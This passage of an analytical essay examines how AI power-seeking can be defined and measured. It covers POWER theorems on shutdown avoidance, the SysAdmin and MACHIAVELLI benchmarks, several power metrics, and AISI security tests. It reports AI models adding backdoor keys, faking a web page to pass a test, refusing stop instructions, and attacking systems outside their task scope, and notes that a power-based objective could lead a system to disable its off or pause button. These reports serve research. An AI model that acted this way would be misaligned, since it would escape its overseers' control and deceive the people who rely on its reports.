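Turner and colleagues prove that a similar result holds whatever the three numbers are, and in much larger environments. If the options on the right include a copy of all the options on the left, then going right is optimal for "most" reward functions. The proof starts with any reward function that makes left strictly better and swaps the rewards of the places on the left with those of their copies on the right, which makes right strictly better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so the functions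 that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

As in the earlier result about positions, "most" means only that at least as many shufflings of the rewards favour right as favour left. A tie would satisfy this, although the paper also shows that more shufflings favour right when it offers something useful that left lacks. Every shuffling again has equal weight, so what holds for most reward functions may not hold for most agents.

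The theorem applies to the fork only if the agent cannot reach the places on either road by some other route. The version that covers every discount rate also requires the two sides to match step by step, which happens in few environments. A second version covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For these agents, the analyst needs to compare only the places, or repeating loops of places, where they could end up.

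This second version leads to the best-known conclusion, which is about shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost remains in a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including many unrelated to the game's usual score. An AI system that can be switched off for good is in a similar position. If there are 99 other lasting outcomes and exactly one of the hundred is best, 99% of the shufflings put the best outcome somewhere other than shutdown.

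Optimal agents do not necessarily seek POWER. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go north from its starting state, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are independent and uniform, going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and going north-east with probability 2/3, so an optimal agent will usually choose the option with less POWER.

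A traveller could face a choice with the same numbers. If she goes north, she reaches a town where she can settle or take a road on to a junction. If she goes north-east, she reaches the junction directly and can go on to either of two cities, but she can't return to the town. The town has more POWER because it leaves her three places to settle instead of two. But if she is equally likely to prefer any of the three, she will want one of the cities two times out of three, and then the town is a detour. POWER measures how well an agent could do from a position, averaged over its possible goals, and the position with the most POWER need not be the best next step for most of those goals.

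Limiting the claim to "most" distributions of rewards doesn't remove the problem, as the same environment shows. The junction's lasting outcomes are all available from the town, so north leads to at least as much POWER as north-east for most distributions. But when every state draws its reward independently from the same distribution, shuffling the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged. There is then only one version to count, and in it north is optimal less often than north-east.

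Impatience can also make the option with less POWER more likely to be optimal. In an example from the thesis, one option leads to more POWER at every discount rate above zero when all rewards come from the same distribution. But when high rewards are more common than low ones and the discount rate is 0.12, the other option has about a 91% probability of being optimal. Turner leaves open how often this happens in environments generally.

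Even where POWER and optimality agree, we can't use the theorem to distinguish our two leaders' characters. It concerns which actions would be best for most goals a leader in a given office might have, and the answer is the same whether a pacifist or a conqueror holds that office. It could serve as a first guess about a leader whom nobody had observed, but the restrained leader's record should count for much more.

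### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that these results establish a dangerous degree of power-seeking, and gives several reasons in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and again in his 2026 paper. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent could protect its options without taking anyone else's. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

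Turner and colleagues only conjecture that keeping options open leads to taking resources from others, and they state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They do have a good reply on shutdown, which is that people rely on being able to turn off a system that misbehaves. The thesis also proves that as the power at stake increases, a larger share of possible settings for an agent leads it to seek power. But that share doesn't measure how much any one agent would sacrifice for power, so I think Thorstad's objection stands.

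Thorstad's 2026 paper adds an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. By the same reasoning, engineers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would find the ways of counting sheep much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

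We can repair the argument by counting only the differences an agent is likely to care about. An agent with goals about the outside world would value every state in Dreamland about equally, and would usually find something better outside. It would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it would avoid shutdown. I find this convincing, but it requires an assumption about the agent's goals, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed to need none.

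Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives us a man who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that man. If we add blackmail and murder as options, the share of shufflings that favour a crime rises from a half to three-quarters, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, AI developers choose training data and rewards with some care, and the theorems don't account for those choices.

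Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The thesis extends the results beyond optimal agents to "retargetable" decision procedures, which can be directed at many different goals by changing their settings. Useful training methods are often retargetable. The number of goals that favour power is some evidence about whether an AI system will end up seeking it if training controls the system's goals only loosely, but hardly matters if training controls them tightly. The disagreement is therefore largely about how reliable training is, which a theorem about environments can't settle.

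Thorstad also finds it odd that the models describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but simple enough to only maximize a reward. This objection seems weaker to me, because an optimal policy describes behaviour, and an agent with sophisticated reasoning could follow one as easily as a simple agent could.

He argues more convincingly that existing language models already understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. In his thesis, Turner responds to a similar point by noting that an AI system may know what people want without being motivated to do it. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what it would do with real permissions.

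Turner has since warned against inferring too much from the environment. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (Turner, 2026) responds to the claim that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about the psychology of AI. Turner grants that such arguments contain some truth, but holds that nobody can predict bad outcomes without taking a stance on how AI systems will tend to select plans. He doesn't argue that advanced AI is safe. When a commenter suggested that "psychology" sounds too human and that the point is about the processes inside the system, Turner agreed, though he later called the word pretty good despite its flaws.

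The best reply to Turner is that the stance can be very modest. If nearly every plan that achieves a difficult goal also gains power, then a process that selects plans for their success will usually select one that gains power. This is a good reason to worry about systems that we know search for successful plans. But researchers still have to test a particular system's behavior to learn whether it searches this way and what else affects its choice of plans.

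### Observing what agents do

*SysAdmin*, by Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, puts language models in charge of a Linux computer inside an isolated test environment. A model types commands, records its reasoning alongside each one, and signals when it has finished a task. Each run has ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The model receives the names of all the tasks at the start and its test results as it works.

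The researchers define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. They don't calculate POWER. A model that needs high privileges for a task can use them without penalty. In one task, the model has to make a remote-login service accept only digital keys. A model that also adds its own key to the administrator's account has given itself a way back in, which counts as power-seeking. The test covers five dimensions:

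- Self-preservation includes resisting shutdown and setting up ways to keep running.
- Increasing autonomy includes unnecessary privileges, back doors and attempts to escape the test environment.
- Resource acquisition includes hoarding computing resources and collecting data that the task doesn't need.
- Environment modification includes unauthorized changes to the system and stretching a task to justify more access.
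- Strategic concealment includes tampering with logs and misleading people about what the model has done.

Azarm and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, none of which is among the strongest models today. In some runs, they warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In others, they warned it that people would review its work for shortcuts, gave both warnings, or gave neither. Each model did ten runs in each condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

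Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the records and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. It flagged 14 with no warning, 7 with the termination threat alone, 15 with the review warning alone and 15 with both. The termination threat didn't cause a large increase in self-preservation, but the counts are too small to show that it reduced power-seeking.

Human reviewers confirmed 40 of the 51 flags and rejected 11. They also checked a random sample of 51 tasks that the judge had not flagged, agreed that all were harmless, and found the same when they sampled more. From this they assumed that the judge had missed nothing in the remaining records. They then corrected the estimates with the formula

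θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share of tasks flagged, q₀ is the share of harmless tasks that the judge correctly passed, and q₁ is the share of power-seeking tasks that it caught. Here q₀ is 2,749/2,760, or 0.996, and q₁ is assumed to be 1. For all the models together, the formula turns 1.82% into 1.43%, which is simply 40 cases out of 2,800.

| Model | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
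| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

The estimates depend heavily on the assumption about missed cases. Fifty-one clean checks are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with the judge having missed something in almost 6% of the tasks it passed. That rate would mean more than 150 further cases, several times the number confirmed. The extra checks narrow this range, but the low estimates still rely partly on records that no human reviewed.

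As a positive control, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand beyond its tasks and persist despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs as power-seeking, and the human reviewers agreed. This rules out a judge that never flags power-seeking, but it doesn't show that the judge would detect a single subtle step in an otherwise ordinary run. The control also tested only one model, which was the same model used as the judge.

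Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was the highest, but it may not reflect a desire for power. After finishing a task, the model sometimes guessed what the next one involved from its name and started work without instructions. In one run it invented a data-processing project and installed software for it. The researchers regard much of this as hallucination. Such mistakes can still do damage, but better instructions might prevent them more easily than they would stop a system that was trying to gain more control.

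The score excluded some worrying behaviour. During some runs, the researchers sent the model a security alert with a verification code and an instruction to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40%. The researchers recorded the refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. The refusals may have been sensible, since the alerts reached Claude as ordinary user messages and, as it argued, someone could have stolen the code. But if an operator really had needed to stop the work, refusing out of caution would have obstructed them as much as refusing out of defiance.

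The judge also put each incident in only one category. When GPT-5.2 couldn't pass a test that looked up a web page, it set up a fake copy of the page on its own machine and redirected the address there. This altered the system without permission, but the judge counted it only as cheating on the test. A different set of categories could have produced noticeably higher power-seeking scores from the same records.

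### Rates near zero

Even a low rate of power-seeking per task can add up over many tasks. If every task carried an independent 1.43% chance of power-seeking, an agent would have about a 76% chance of seeking power at least once in a hundred tasks. Most of the incidents in *SysAdmin* were minor, so this isn't the probability of a disaster. But a company that runs millions of tasks should expect to see power-seeking regularly.

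Even if the 400 tasks had been independent, a score of zero would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.7% at the 95% confidence level. The uncertainty is larger than that because the ten tasks in each run shared a conversation and always came in the same order. The result also applies only to short system administration jobs, so it is weak evidence about an agent that works for weeks and gradually builds up control.

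The models had less reason to overstep when the work was easy. The judge flagged 1.0% of the tasks that models finished within five turns, but 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. Hallucination may explain part of the increase, particularly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, a test made up mostly of easy tasks would have given the same models a lower average rate of flagged tasks.

Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record, but it also gave up sooner than the others, typically after four or five turns on a hard task. It completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition, while GPT-5.2 completed up to 75%. None of its 1,576 commands touched the folder that held the tests, so it never learned enough about them to cheat. This may have been because it was honest or because it quit too early to meet much temptation. *SysAdmin* left task success out of the score to separate propensity from ability, but the score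 still can't show what a model would have done if it had been more capable.

*PropensityBench* (2025), another test for language models, deals with this problem by giving models simulated versions of dangerous capabilities. A model that couldn't break into a computer by itself can be offered a simulated tool for doing so. If it declines, lack of skill can't be the reason. The test can therefore reveal a dangerous inclination in a model that is still too weak to act on it, before a more capable successor inherits the same inclination.

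One drawback of simulated tools is that using a tool provided by someone else is easier than discovering a way to gain power, so a model might misuse the tool but never look for such a way on its own. Another is that an obviously dangerous tool may make the model suspect it is being tested. *SysAdmin* does better on both counts because its tasks resemble ordinary work and the model has to find the opportunities itself.

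We could test our two leaders in a war game, much as researchers test language models with simulated tools. Each leader would command the great power's army from the same opening positions, against the same opponents. They would then choose from the same list of options, and Turner's ordering would apply to their choices. If she attacked where he negotiated, the difference couldn't be due to her having fewer soldiers. But players know that nobody dies in a war game, so a leader who is bold in the game may be cautious with a real army.

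## Scores that combine the agent's behaviour with its environment

Comparing the two leaders as if they had the same army reveals something about their characters, but their neighbours are affected by what the leaders do with their real armies. Similarly, a car's top speed shows how much damage it could do, and a questionnaire might show how much its driver enjoys taking risks, but insurance claims depend on how that driver handles that car on the local roads. This is why insurers ask about past accidents.

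A hybrid measure tries to score directly what other people suffer, which depends on what a particular agent does in its environment. A measure of capacity alone would give a high score to every strong actor, however restrained. A central bank, for example, would rank near the top every year because it could bankrupt many of the firms in its country. If a measure covered only propensity, a chess-club treasurer who schemes for every seat on the committee would score high, although nobody outside the club has reason to worry.

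Researchers have built hybrid measures in several ways, and not all of them rise when an agent becomes more aggressive.

### Adding up power over a playthrough

MACHIAVELLI is a collection of 134 text-based games in which a player reads a scene, picks an action from a list and moves on to another scene. The scenes carry labels for the power the player exercises and for misdeeds such as lying and killing. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba and colleagues give the power of a policy π as

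Power(π) = (1/k) × Σ (E_watts + E_money + E_well-being + E_influence),

where the sum runs over k sample playthroughs. Each E is the total for one kind of power over all the scenes in a playthrough. If a player scores 2 for money in one scene, 3 for money in another and 1 for influence in a third, that playthrough adds up to 6. If a second playthrough adds up to 4, the policy's power is 5.

The labels for the four components record different things:

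- Watts stand for the physical impact of the player's actions in a scene.
- Money stands for their economic impact.
- Influence is the direct social influence the player exerts, including how many characters it affects.
- Well-being is how well off everyone in the scene is, including the player.

Mujtaba and colleagues describe power as the ability to influence the state of the world, but most of this formula adds up influence that the player has already used. A rich character who doesn't spend the fortune has plenty of ability but gets a low score. The well-being label is even odder because, as worded, it would give a high score to a player who attended a happy wedding without having done anything.

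The experiment used ten of the games. For each game, the researchers trained one agent to earn as many game points as possible and a second agent with an "artificial conscience", a language model that predicts whether an action is immoral, harmful or power-seeking. When an action's prediction was bad enough, training subtracted a penalty from the action's value. The researchers also tested Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. They did not train it on the games, and it chose actions from a written prompt. One version of the prompt included instructions to be a good person and not to be power-hungry.

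Power scores are scaled so that an agent picking actions at random averages 100 over 1,000 playthroughs. Points are percentages of those available.

| Agent | Game points | Well-being | Physical | Money | Social | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.67 | 164.43 | 173.18 | 150.93 | 167.29 | 163.67 |
| Trained with penalty | 27.65 | 104.28 | 108.80 | 112.67 | 102.04 | 106.31 |
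| Llama 2 7B | 12.84 | 100.78 | 100.00 | 102.84 | 98.60 | 100.96 |
| Llama 2 7B, asked to be good | 12.39 | 104.20 | 100.17 | 97.09 | 83.82 | 99.35 |

The penalty removed about 90% of the trained agent's excess power over random play, while the agent kept 93% of its points. The agent therefore didn't need most of the extra power to do well. This is fairly good evidence of restraint, because the agent had shown that it could play.

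Llama earned barely more points than random play, so its score of 100.96, which looks almost as reassuring, could reflect either restraint or an inability to make progress. The total doesn't separate the two, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might score quite differently.

Dividing power by points doesn't solve the problem, because the random player would get the worst score even though it has no inclinations. It would score 8.3, compared with 7.9 for Llama, 5.5 for the agent trained only for points and 3.8 for the agent with the penalty. It makes more sense to report power and points separately and to call an agent restrained only if it has high points and low power.

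Skill matters more to this total than one might expect. Mujtaba and colleagues also took the agent trained for points and steered it towards power while it played, using separate programs that predicted which actions carried each power label. With 80% of the weight on those predictions, its total averaged 112.9, compared with 163.67 without steering. The predictions included many false positives, which must explain part of the gap. Even so, the comparison suggests that an agent that seeks power in every scene can end up with less of it than one that plays well.

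The results also varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 193 around the trained agent's average physical score of 173. A different choice of ten games could easily have produced a much smaller excess. Playthroughs also differ in length, and the formula adds up the scores from each scene without dividing by the number of scenes, so an agent that survives longer will tend to score higher. This may partly explain why the trained agent also exceeded random play on every misdeed the researchers counted, from spying to trespassing. It is probably not the whole explanation, since the agent with the penalty earned nearly as many points without the same excess.

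### Following POWER along a path

POWER doesn't depend on what an agent chooses, but an observer can turn it into a hybrid measure by plotting the POWER of each state an agent visits. The plot then depends on both the agent's policy, which determines the states it visits, and the environment, which determines the POWER of each state.

The expansionist leader's railway, for example, gives her no choices for a year and then a choice of nine lasting outcomes. With uniform random rewards and a discount rate of 0.5, her POWER is 0.70 while she waits, rises to 0.90 when the railway opens, and falls to 0.50 once she has committed to one outcome. Many plans that build up power and then use it up might follow this pattern.

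The rise depends heavily on her patience. At a discount rate of 0.99, the same plot rises only from 0.896 to 0.90. For a perfectly patient agent whose actions have guaranteed results, the plot could show losses but never gains.

It is also unclear how to turn the plot into a score. For the version that starts at 0.70, the peak is 0.90, the final value is 0.50 and the net change is −0.20. The peak is the most useful to a worried neighbour, who wants to know how many options the leader will have at her strongest. The final value is a poor measure of success, because a leader who gets the outcome she most wanted and one who ends up with the outcome she least wanted both finish at 0.50.

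Like POWER, the plot assumes ideal play from each point onwards. The correction for an agent's limited skill would work here too, but an observer would have to estimate her skill at every point along the path.

### What one agent could take from another

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure power between pairs of agents. They ask how much worse one agent would do if the other made a single hostile move:

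power of j over i = (i's expected return if everyone follows their usual policy) − (i's expected return if j makes the move that is worst for i, then goes back to its usual policy).

In one game, two players earn 3 each by cooperating. Either can instead make a hostile move that leaves the other with nothing, so each has a power of 3 over the other. A player can also defend, which guarantees it 2 whatever the other does and reduces the other's power over it to zero. If a player subtracts λ times the other's power from its own reward, cooperating is worth 3 − 3λ and defending is worth 2, so defending is better once λ exceeds 1/3.

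The same trade-off appears in a simulated kitchen where two agents make soup. Each has a private pot and can also reach a shared pot that is closer. They make the most soups, nine, when one uses the shared pot, but the other can then ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight soups and neither can ruin the other's.

Agents trained only to make soup earned a reward of 104.9. The power over each of them, summed over all steps, was 217 for one and 204 for the other. Agents trained with a power penalty earned 94.4, a tenth less, but those sums fell to 86 and 77, so they were much less dependent on each other. The case for accepting a slightly lower reward was stronger in a variant where mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion, with a penalty of 100,000.

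This measure depends on the behaviour of the potential victim as well as the potential attacker. The cook who moves to a private pot reduces the other cook's power without changing the other cook. Similarly, a small country can reduce a neighbour's power over it by finding a second gas supplier.

Surprisingly, this measure can score a habitual aggressor below a peaceful neighbour with the same options. Li and Dennis give an example in which one player does badly whatever a second player does, and conclude that the second has no power over the first, because the harm is inevitable. If a neighbour could destroy all 10 units of your harvest in a season but usually leaves you alone, its power over you is 10. If it usually burns 9 units, its power is 1, because it can threaten only the one unit that is left.

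That result is sensible as a measure of how much you depend on someone's continued good behaviour, but it would be a poor guide to who is likely to burn your fields. Considering only one hostile move also leaves out slow campaigns, in which no single step does much damage. Li and Dennis mention longer deviations as further work.

### A person's power under an AI system's policy

A score can also leave out the AI system's own power and measure how its behaviour affects people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes such a metric as an objective for AI systems. It estimates how many different goals a person could reliably achieve, given what the AI system and other people are likely to do.

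Each possible goal is an event, such as arriving at a particular place. For each goal g, the calculation finds V(g), the probability that the person achieves it if that is what she wants. The person's power in bits is then

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals. Heitzig and Potham usually set ζ at 2, so that reliable options count for more than doubtful ones.

Suppose a woman in a lobby can stay there or ask an AI-controlled lift to take her to any of four offices, and she knows which button to press for each. If the lift always obeys, she can achieve any of the five goals with certainty, which gives her log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If it ignores half of her requests at random, each office has a probability of 1/2 and adds 1/4 to the sum, so the total is 2 and she has 1 bit. If the lift never moves, she has 0 bits. Her score changes with the lift's policy, even though its machinery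 is the same in all three cases.

The result also depends on what she expects the lift to do. Under the metric, she expects the worst action that the AI system has not ruled out by a commitment. If the lift would always obey but has not committed to doing so, she has no reason to prefer the right button. If she chooses at random between the four buttons and staying put, she has a one-in-five chance of reaching the office she wants. The sum falls to 1.16 and her power to 0.21 bits. The lift could restore the full 2.32 bits by labelling its buttons and committing to follow the labels.

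Heitzig and Potham also account for mistakes by modelling people as more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. Adding options eventually reduces a person's power, because she picks the wrong one too often. If she is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any one wrong option, her power peaks at about 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 100 options, it would be only 1.5 bits, although her empowerment would be more than 6 bits.

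In a small test, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot to increase a person's power in a grid of rooms with a locked door. The robot never learned where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the metric can produce helpful behaviour in a simple world, but not that it would do so in a complicated one.

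A good score for people is little evidence of the AI system's own capacity. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI system doing research could share all its findings and still gain more power than the people it serves, because only the system could understand some of them. The obedient lift could also strand the woman tomorrow, which would reduce her power by 2.32 bits. Comparing her power under the two policies reintroduces the dependence that Li and Dennis measure.

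The objective can also give an AI system an incentive to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham find that a system would generally disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also disable its pause button if it estimated that it was helpful enough. They also warn that a system might mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would lead to worse results. They call for independent adversarial testing of the whole approach before anyone relies on it.

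### Attempts and successes

A hybrid score can hide which of its parts made it high or low. In September 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI models on security tasks in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

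A completion rate is the product of two other rates:

completion rate = attempt rate × success rate among attempts.

Many combinations of attempt rate and success rate would fit the published numbers. If Astra and Sol each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%. If each succeeded in 80% of its attempts, Astra tried in about 37% of runs and Sol in about 8%. Sol may even have tried twice as often as Astra but nearly always failed.

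Help Net Security gives no separate attempt rates, but it quotes AISI as finding that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities, such as creating fake identities, at a higher rate than the two older models. This suggests that Astra also made more attempts, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that gets stuck early will carry out fewer of these activities even if it would have been just as likely to continue.

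There is good evidence that the models differ in skill. In another AISI test, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had explicit instructions to take control of a simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. OpenAI claims that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. If that were also true in AISI's simulation, Astra's higher completion rate would have to come from skill. But OpenAI is describing its own model, and a model that behaves well in ordinary work can still behave badly in a security test.

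AISI's figures also depend on details of the environment. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The same model might have attacked less often if a person had answered "no". The models may also have noticed that the setting was simulated, which AISI regards as the main limitation of its results.

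Attempts can be counted, at least roughly. In its report on a separate incident, in which agents exceeded the limits of a cyber test, AISI counted actions outside the permitted scope instead of completed attacks. It found 17 in 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 2 in 35 runs with Sol. These figures come closer to measuring propensity, though a persistent agent can add several actions in a single run.

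The completion rate is useful for deciding whether to deploy a model in a similar setting soon, but the separate rates of attempt and success are more useful for predicting what will happen after a change. A model that attempts attacks in 60% of runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts has a completion rate of 6%. If its successor attempts attacks as often and never fails, the completion rate will rise to 60%. Better training might reduce the attempts, while better defences would reduce the successes, so developers need the separate rates to decide which to work on.

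### Choosing the weights

There is no obvious exchange rate for adding watts to money. The MACHIAVELLI formula adds its four components without rescaling them, so the component with the largest numbers has the most effect on the total. Asking Llama to be good reduced its social score from 98.60 to 83.82, but its total power fell only from 100.96 to 99.35. A plain average of the four scores in the table would have reduced the total to 96.3. Social influence probably has little effect on the published total because its raw numbers are small.

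Changing how much each kind of power counts can reverse a ranking. If only well-being counted, the version of Llama asked to be good would be the more powerful of the two, at 104.20 against 100.78, but it would be clearly the less powerful if only social influence counted. Whether the request reduced the model's power therefore depends on the weighting.

The choice of weights can change the ranking of two agents only when the components differ in how they order them. The agent trained for points scored above the agent with the penalty on all four components, and the agent with the penalty scored above the ordinary version of Llama on all four, so no set of positive weights can change that order. An analyst can check for this before debating the weights, and can report the ranking as uncertain where the components give different orders.

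Leaving out a kind of power gives it a weight of zero, so refusing to choose weights isn't neutral either. Choosing weights for a stated reason is better. Heitzig and Potham do this when they combine the power of several people. For each person, they subtract 2^(−W), where W is the person's power in bits. Two people with one bit each contribute −1/2 − 1/2 = −1. If an AI system takes away one person's last bit, that person alone contributes −1, and the total stays below −1 however much power the other person gains. The formula builds in a moral judgement, which people can see and dispute, that nobody should lose their last real choice for someone else's benefit.

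Choosing the exponent ζ is also a judgement. With ζ at 2, the woman had 1 bit when the lift ignored half of the requests. With ζ at 1, she would have had 1.58 bits, because uncertain options would have counted for more. Someone who cares mainly about having a chance might prefer to set ζ at 1, while someone who has to catch a train might prefer 2.

### Gained compared with what?

Unlike power held, power gained has to be measured against a baseline. Suppose an investor starts with £100 and ends the decade with £130. An untouched fund would have grown to £140, while random trading would have left her with £60 after fees. She has gained £30 compared with her starting point, lost £10 compared with doing nothing, and gained £70 compared with random trading. All three figures are correct, but only the first can be calculated from her own balances alone.

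An agent's own expectations make an especially awkward baseline, because even the most successful conqueror, if its beliefs are accurate, could not expect to gain anything relative to them. The expectations already include the gains from any plan that is certain to work, such as the annexation of the valley, and uncertain plans bring no gain on average. Suppose a prospector's land has an even chance of containing oil. Her prospects are worth 0.9 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't, so they are worth 0.7 before she drills. Drilling will either raise or lower them by 0.2, so the average change is zero. If she drills badly, the average change is negative.

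Measuring the gain against an outsider's expectations gives a more familiar answer, but the size of the gain then depends on how much the outsider already knew. A neighbour with a good spy would record a smaller gain from the annexation than the other neighbours did, because he had already counted the valley as hers.

Counting observable things, such as money or territory, avoids these puzzles. The MACHIAVELLI labels use this approach. But an agent can gain power in a form nobody counts, for example by collecting secrets or favours. This is more likely if the agent knows about the count and has a reason to keep it low.

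Zero is not a natural baseline for such counts either. Mujtaba and colleagues included an agent that used the labels to avoid chosen kinds of behaviour. When it tried to avoid economic power, it still collected 39% as much as an agent playing at random. Some scenes apparently give the player economic power whichever option it picks. An agent can hardly be blamed for power it could not avoid, although the people it affects may care about the total.

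Using random play as a baseline accounts for what the environment offers, but the score then depends on how the designer lists the options. If a scene offers one way to steal and one way to leave, a random player steals half the time. An agent that always steals then scores 200 on a scale where random play is 100. If the designer adds three more ways to leave, the random player steals a fifth of the time and the same agent scores 500, although it is no greedier and the victim loses the same amount.

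The best baseline depends on the decision. It is what would happen with the system switched off if the choice is whether to deploy an AI system, and what the other system would do in the same job if the choice is between two. Neither baseline is easy to observe, but researchers can simulate the same situation with and without a given system, while historians can't rerun events without a given leader.

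## The two leaders compared in numbers

The two leaders are easier to compare with some invented numbers. Suppose the minor state holds 10 units of power, and its leader could gain at most 10 more in a single term. The major state holds 100, and its leader could gain at most 100 more. She takes 80% of the gain open to her, and he takes 5% of the gain open to him:

her gain = 0.80 × 10 = 8

his gain = 0.05 × 100 = 5.

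She ranks first on power gained, although he could have gained ten times as much as she could.

Both leaders are hypothetical. To compare real leaders, an analyst would have to convert soldiers, money and alliances into a single number, and most of the argument would be about how to do that. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, warns that rankings of national power can give false confidence and draw attention to the metric instead of the power.

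Each leader's propensity is the percentage of the available value that the leader takes. The small state's leader might reach 80% by taking one chance worth 8 and refusing another worth 2. The great power's leader might reach 5% by taking one chance worth 5 and refusing another worth 95. Each would have taken one chance out of two, so an observer who only counted choices would call them equally aggressive.

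### When the smaller agent comes out ahead

Let p be the share of the possible gain that a leader takes, and G the most that the leader could gain. She gains more than he does when

p(minor) × G(minor) > p(major) × G(major),

which is the same as

p(minor) / p(major) > G(major) / G(minor).

The small state's leader has 16 times the propensity of the great power's leader, while he could gain 10 times as much as she could. Since 16 is more than 10, she ranks higher.

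The great power's leader outranks the small state's leader if he takes more than 8% of his possible gain. If he stays at 5%, he outranks her if she takes less than 50% of her possible gain, the most he could gain rises above 160, or the most she could gain falls below 6.25.

The ranking is therefore much more sensitive to errors in his percentage than in hers. An observer could overestimate hers by almost 30 points and still rank the two correctly, but underestimating his by just over 3 points would reverse the order. Small percentages are also hard to measure, as the *SysAdmin* test of language models showed.

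Any leader of the minor state can gain at most a tenth of what the great power's leader could. The great power's leader therefore outranks all of them once he takes more than 10% of his possible gain. If he could gain a thousand times as much as they could, the threshold would be 0.1%. So when two agents are very unequal, the weaker one can rank first on power gained only if the stronger one is almost completely restrained.

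### How the ranking depends on the measure

| Measure | Minor leader | Major leader | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power held at the start | 10 | 100 | Major |
| Most the leader could gain | 10 | 100 | Major |
| Share of that gain taken | 80% | 5% | Minor |
| Power gained | 8 | 5 | Minor |
| Power held at the end | 18 | 105 | Major |
| Score with random choice at 100 | 160 | 10 | Minor |

At the end of the term she is still far weaker than he is. How soon she could catch up depends on whether her gains increase what she can gain next. If her possible gain stays at 10 per term and his at 100, she needs 30 terms to catch up. But if each state can gain up to as much as it already holds, her power grows by 80% a term and his by 5%. She then passes him in the fifth term, with about 189 units against 128. A rival can learn very little from the power gained in one term if possible gains are fixed,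 but it is a useful early warning if they grow with the power a state holds.

For the last row of the table, suppose that a leader who chose at random would take half of the possible gain on average. That is 5 units in the minor state and 50 in the major one. If we set those averages at 100, her gain of 8 becomes 160 and his gain of 5 becomes 10. In general the score is

100 × pG / (G/2) = 200p,

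so G cancels out and only propensity remains. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* uses the same kind of scale, but its agents all play the same games, so the scaling doesn't hide any difference in their positions. With two leaders in different offices, it removes the tenfold difference in what they could gain.

The cancellation also requires that a random leader would gain the same share of the possible gain in both offices. If almost every option in the major office were peaceful, and a random leader gained only 2 units there, the restrained leader's 5 units would score 250 and he would rank above the aggressive leader.

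Measuring growth in proportion to what a state already holds also changes the break-even point. On a scale that counts doublings, as empowerment does, going from 10 to 18 units is a gain of 0.85 doublings, while going from 100 to 105 is a gain of 0.07. To match her, he would have to enlarge his state by 80% instead of 8%.

### Swapping the leaders

Suppose the leaders exchange offices and each still takes the same share of the possible gain.

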